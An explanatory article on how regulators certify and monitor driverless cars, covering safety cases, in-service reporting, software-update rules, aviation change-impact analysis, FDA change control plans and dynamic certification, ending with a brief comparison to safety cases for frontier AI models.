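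The EU's 2022 regulation requires documents from the manufacturer as well as tests, which the EU justifies by the complexity of automated driving systems (EUR-Lex). Tests alone give limited assurance. If a car passes all 100 tests in a random sample from ordinary use, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than 3 per cent of scenarios. Passing 100 published tests supports an even weaker claim, because engineers can tune the car to pass them. Flexible rules are also easier to fit into different legal systems, as Sidley points out.

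The disadvantage is that two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same car. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) accepts the principle behind the draft's requirement that a car drive as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but argues that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also wants existing US vehicle standards to remain binding for manufacturers that submit a safety case.

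Fixed tests would still be useful as a minimum. A car that hits a pedestrian in a simple daylight test should fail, however good its documentation is. In a Consumer Reports survey, 79 per cent of US adults supported a "vision test" to check that driverless cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. But such a test would reveal only basic faults.

### Reports from the road

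After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Each car also has to store data about safety-relevant events in a standard format so that investigators can retrieve the data.

In-service monitoring can detect problems that nobody listed before release, but only if the reports contain the right information. Consumer Reports wants companies to state whether the car had left its operating domain, whether a system had failed and whether a remote operator was helping. It also asks for the miles driven, so others can calculate crash rates.

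Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly that a software version is moderately worse, so the European Commission has proposed also tracking warning signs such as near misses. In a fleet that averages 12 injury crashes a month, a rise of at least 25 per cent happens by chance in about one month in five. If the fleet also averages 48 near misses a month, a rise that large in near misses happens by chance in about one month in 20. It is therefore stronger evidence of a real change than an equal rise in crashes, although it might not lead to more injuries.

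GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the Commission tested possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time. But the recordings come from human drivers, and a driverless car might keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and still overlook a pedestrian.

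In October 2026, the Commission also proposed an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Thousands of cars may run the same software, so a bad update can make all of them dangerous on the same day. Another proposal would define the steps that follow a finding on the road, including a correction and a review of the approval.

### When the software or the operating domain changes

The safety case has to stay valid when a manufacturer updates the software or extends the operating domain. For example, a company that wants to drive its daytime shuttle at night needs new evidence that the shuttle can detect people in the dark. But negotiators have not settled all the practical questions. In May 2026, their working group still listed "system updates and thresholds" among its topics for later.

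A separate regulation, No. 156, covers software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its new version requires an identification number for software updates on cars already registered. It also allows manufacturers to apply for new approvals that separate the software of older cars from that of new ones. Tests should not be repeated unnecessarily, but it is difficult to decide which ones need repeating.

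The Netherlands has proposed going further with an "AI management system". According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), this would regulate how a company collects data, trains and checks its models, and controls changes, so the company would not need a new approval for each model update. This would make monthly releases much easier. But a company can follow a good procedure and still train a worse network, and the authority would have to rely on the company's own tests to detect that.

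Britain has examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car. This would let a supplier sell the same system to several manufacturers without a full assessment for each vehicle. British officials noted that some requirements are hard to divide between the supplier and the manufacturer, that the supplier might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A driving system that works in a small car may brake too late in a heavy van, so someone would still have to test the combination of system and vehicle.

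Japan has raised a different problem, concerning "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting sensor data to choosing how to drive. Because these systems have no separate detector or planner, engineers can't limit their checks to the part they changed. Finding the cause of a collision, which the draft guidance requires during approval testing, is also harder. Japan has proposed discussing whether such systems need their own requirements.

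### Change-impact analysis in aviation

Aviation regulators have long required engineers to work out the effects of a software change. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, this is called change-impact analysis. Engineers identify the requirements and code that change, then look for other parts the change could affect. They trace where data goes and which functions call one another, and check whether everything still runs on time. They then verify all the affected parts again, even those whose code hasn't changed.

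Suppose a driverless car's software stores distances in metres and engineers change the unit to centimetres. The change may take only one line, but every function that reads a distance could now be wrong by a factor of 100. Engineers can find these functions by tracing the data, and then test them. They can keep the existing evidence for the door locks if the door-lock code uses no distances and shares no resources with the changed code.

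US rules also divide changes to an aircraft's design into major and minor. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. The manufacturer has to send the regulator evidence for a major change, but can approve a minor one by an agreed method without sending evidence first. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on engineers recognising how important a change is, which they failed to do with the 737 MAX.

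The method suits conventional code better than neural networks. Retraining can change every weight, so an impact analysis would mark the whole network as affected, and engineers would have to retest all of it. In 2025, the standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way of dealing with retrained models. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

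- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

If a modified model fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer should not release it. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan for software that looks for tumours in lung scans could cover retraining with scans from more hospitals, but not extending the software to diagnose heart disease.

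A similar plan for a car could let engineers retrain the pedestrian detector every month for use on the same roads, if each version passed a fixed set of tests. Extending the system to motorways would need a new application. The regulator would review the set of tests only once, but the engineers would still need to run them every month.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unacceptable detector will eventually pass. Suppose each unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If engineers submit 12 such versions in a year and the results are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one passes. The risk is higher if they use the same images each time and keep adjusting the detector until it does well on them. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs fresh test data and a stricter limit for each test.

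### Dynamic certification

With a predetermined plan, the manufacturer has to describe acceptable changes and tests in advance. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can fully specify the situations an autonomous system will meet. They propose certifying the system for a limited set of uses and contexts, then revising that set as evidence accumulates. A delivery drone might first get permission to carry parcels in a suburb and later in a city centre.

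The proposal has three stages:

1. In early-phase testing, engineers model the system and test it in a laboratory. They describe its parts, the contexts where it should work, the behaviour that counts as success and the variations it must withstand.
2. In transitional testing, they operate it in real surroundings under close control, such as an industrial park with little traffic. They deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
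3. In confirmatory testing, the system works in its permitted uses and contexts under close monitoring. Engineers measure its reliability and check whether it does what its users actually want.

The engineers can return to an earlier stage at any time. If the drone fails in a new situation, they may have to redesign it, or the regulator may have to withdraw permission to use it in that context.

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone that must land wherever it loses its radio connection. If it lands on a delivery robot, the mission fails. They write the requirement as

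$$\phi = \neg\,\text{Crash}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{Goal},$$

which means that no crash may happen before the drone reaches its goal. The model has two unknown probabilities, $p_1$ for losing the connection and $p_2$ for getting it back. At first, the designers assume that the two are equal and calculate that the drone succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time. If tests then show that the probabilities differ, the designers calculate the chance of success for each combination.

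These results can be used to set a condition for use, such as allowing the drone to fly only where $p_1$ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this condition while a city with thick concrete buildings does not. The designers could then install a better radio, or the city could add signal towers. If the drone can land safely on roofs, it can avoid the robot whatever the two probabilities are, but it may have to wait so long that it risks running out of battery.

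A failure rate of 7 per cent would be unacceptable for a real drone flying over a street, and the researchers did not take a real drone through all three stages. Their example shows how a calculation can help decide where a system may operate. They also argue that proof methods do not have to scale to the whole system, because the model needs to provide only part of the evidence. That makes the proof manageable, but engineers have to get the rest of the evidence from testing, and rare failures still require testing over enormous distances.

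### Who bears the remaining risk?

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a medicine first reaches a few patients under close supervision. The comparison supports gradual release, because a complete analysis would never be finished. But unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians have not agreed to take part in testing a car.

Gradual release limits the harm a bad system can cause. Suppose a driverless fleet is ten times as deadly as human drivers, with 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. If it drove the 275 million miles needed to test its death rate, about 30 people would die. If the operator instead stopped the fleet at the first death, there would be a 95 per cent chance of stopping it within 27.5 million miles. This rule would also stop some good fleets, since one as safe as human drivers would have a 26 per cent chance of a death over the same distance.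 Investigators would then have to decide whether the death was bad luck or a sign of a dangerous fault. Gradual release also doesn't make it quicker to show that a good fleet is safe.

The other objection is that manufacturers write the safety cases for their own cars. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. It asks for the regulator or independent experts to assess the safety case. This concern is greatest in the United States, where the regulator mostly acts after cars are on the road. An authority that approves vehicles in advance can reject a weak safety case, but it still depends on the manufacturer for much of the evidence.

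Consumer Reports also wants states and cities to keep their powers over driverless cars. In its survey, 52 per cent of US adults wanted local governments to decide whether and how such cars may operate, and 21 per cent did not. Local officials may be the first to learn that cars are blocking fire engines or ignoring school crossings. But differing local rules would force manufacturers to prepare different evidence for each city, the kind of duplication the UN rules are meant to reduce.

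### Safety cases for AI models

Some AI companies have begun to use the same approach for their models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff and then to release. As with dynamic certification, more people get access as the model passes each stage. But a driverless car's safety case can be limited to certain roads and weather, whereas people use a general-purpose model for many tasks, from homework to writing software. Tests of a few uses provide little evidence about the others, and employees may use a model differently from the public. The objection to manufacturers judging their own cars also applies if the company that builds a model writes its safety case and decides whether it is good enough.
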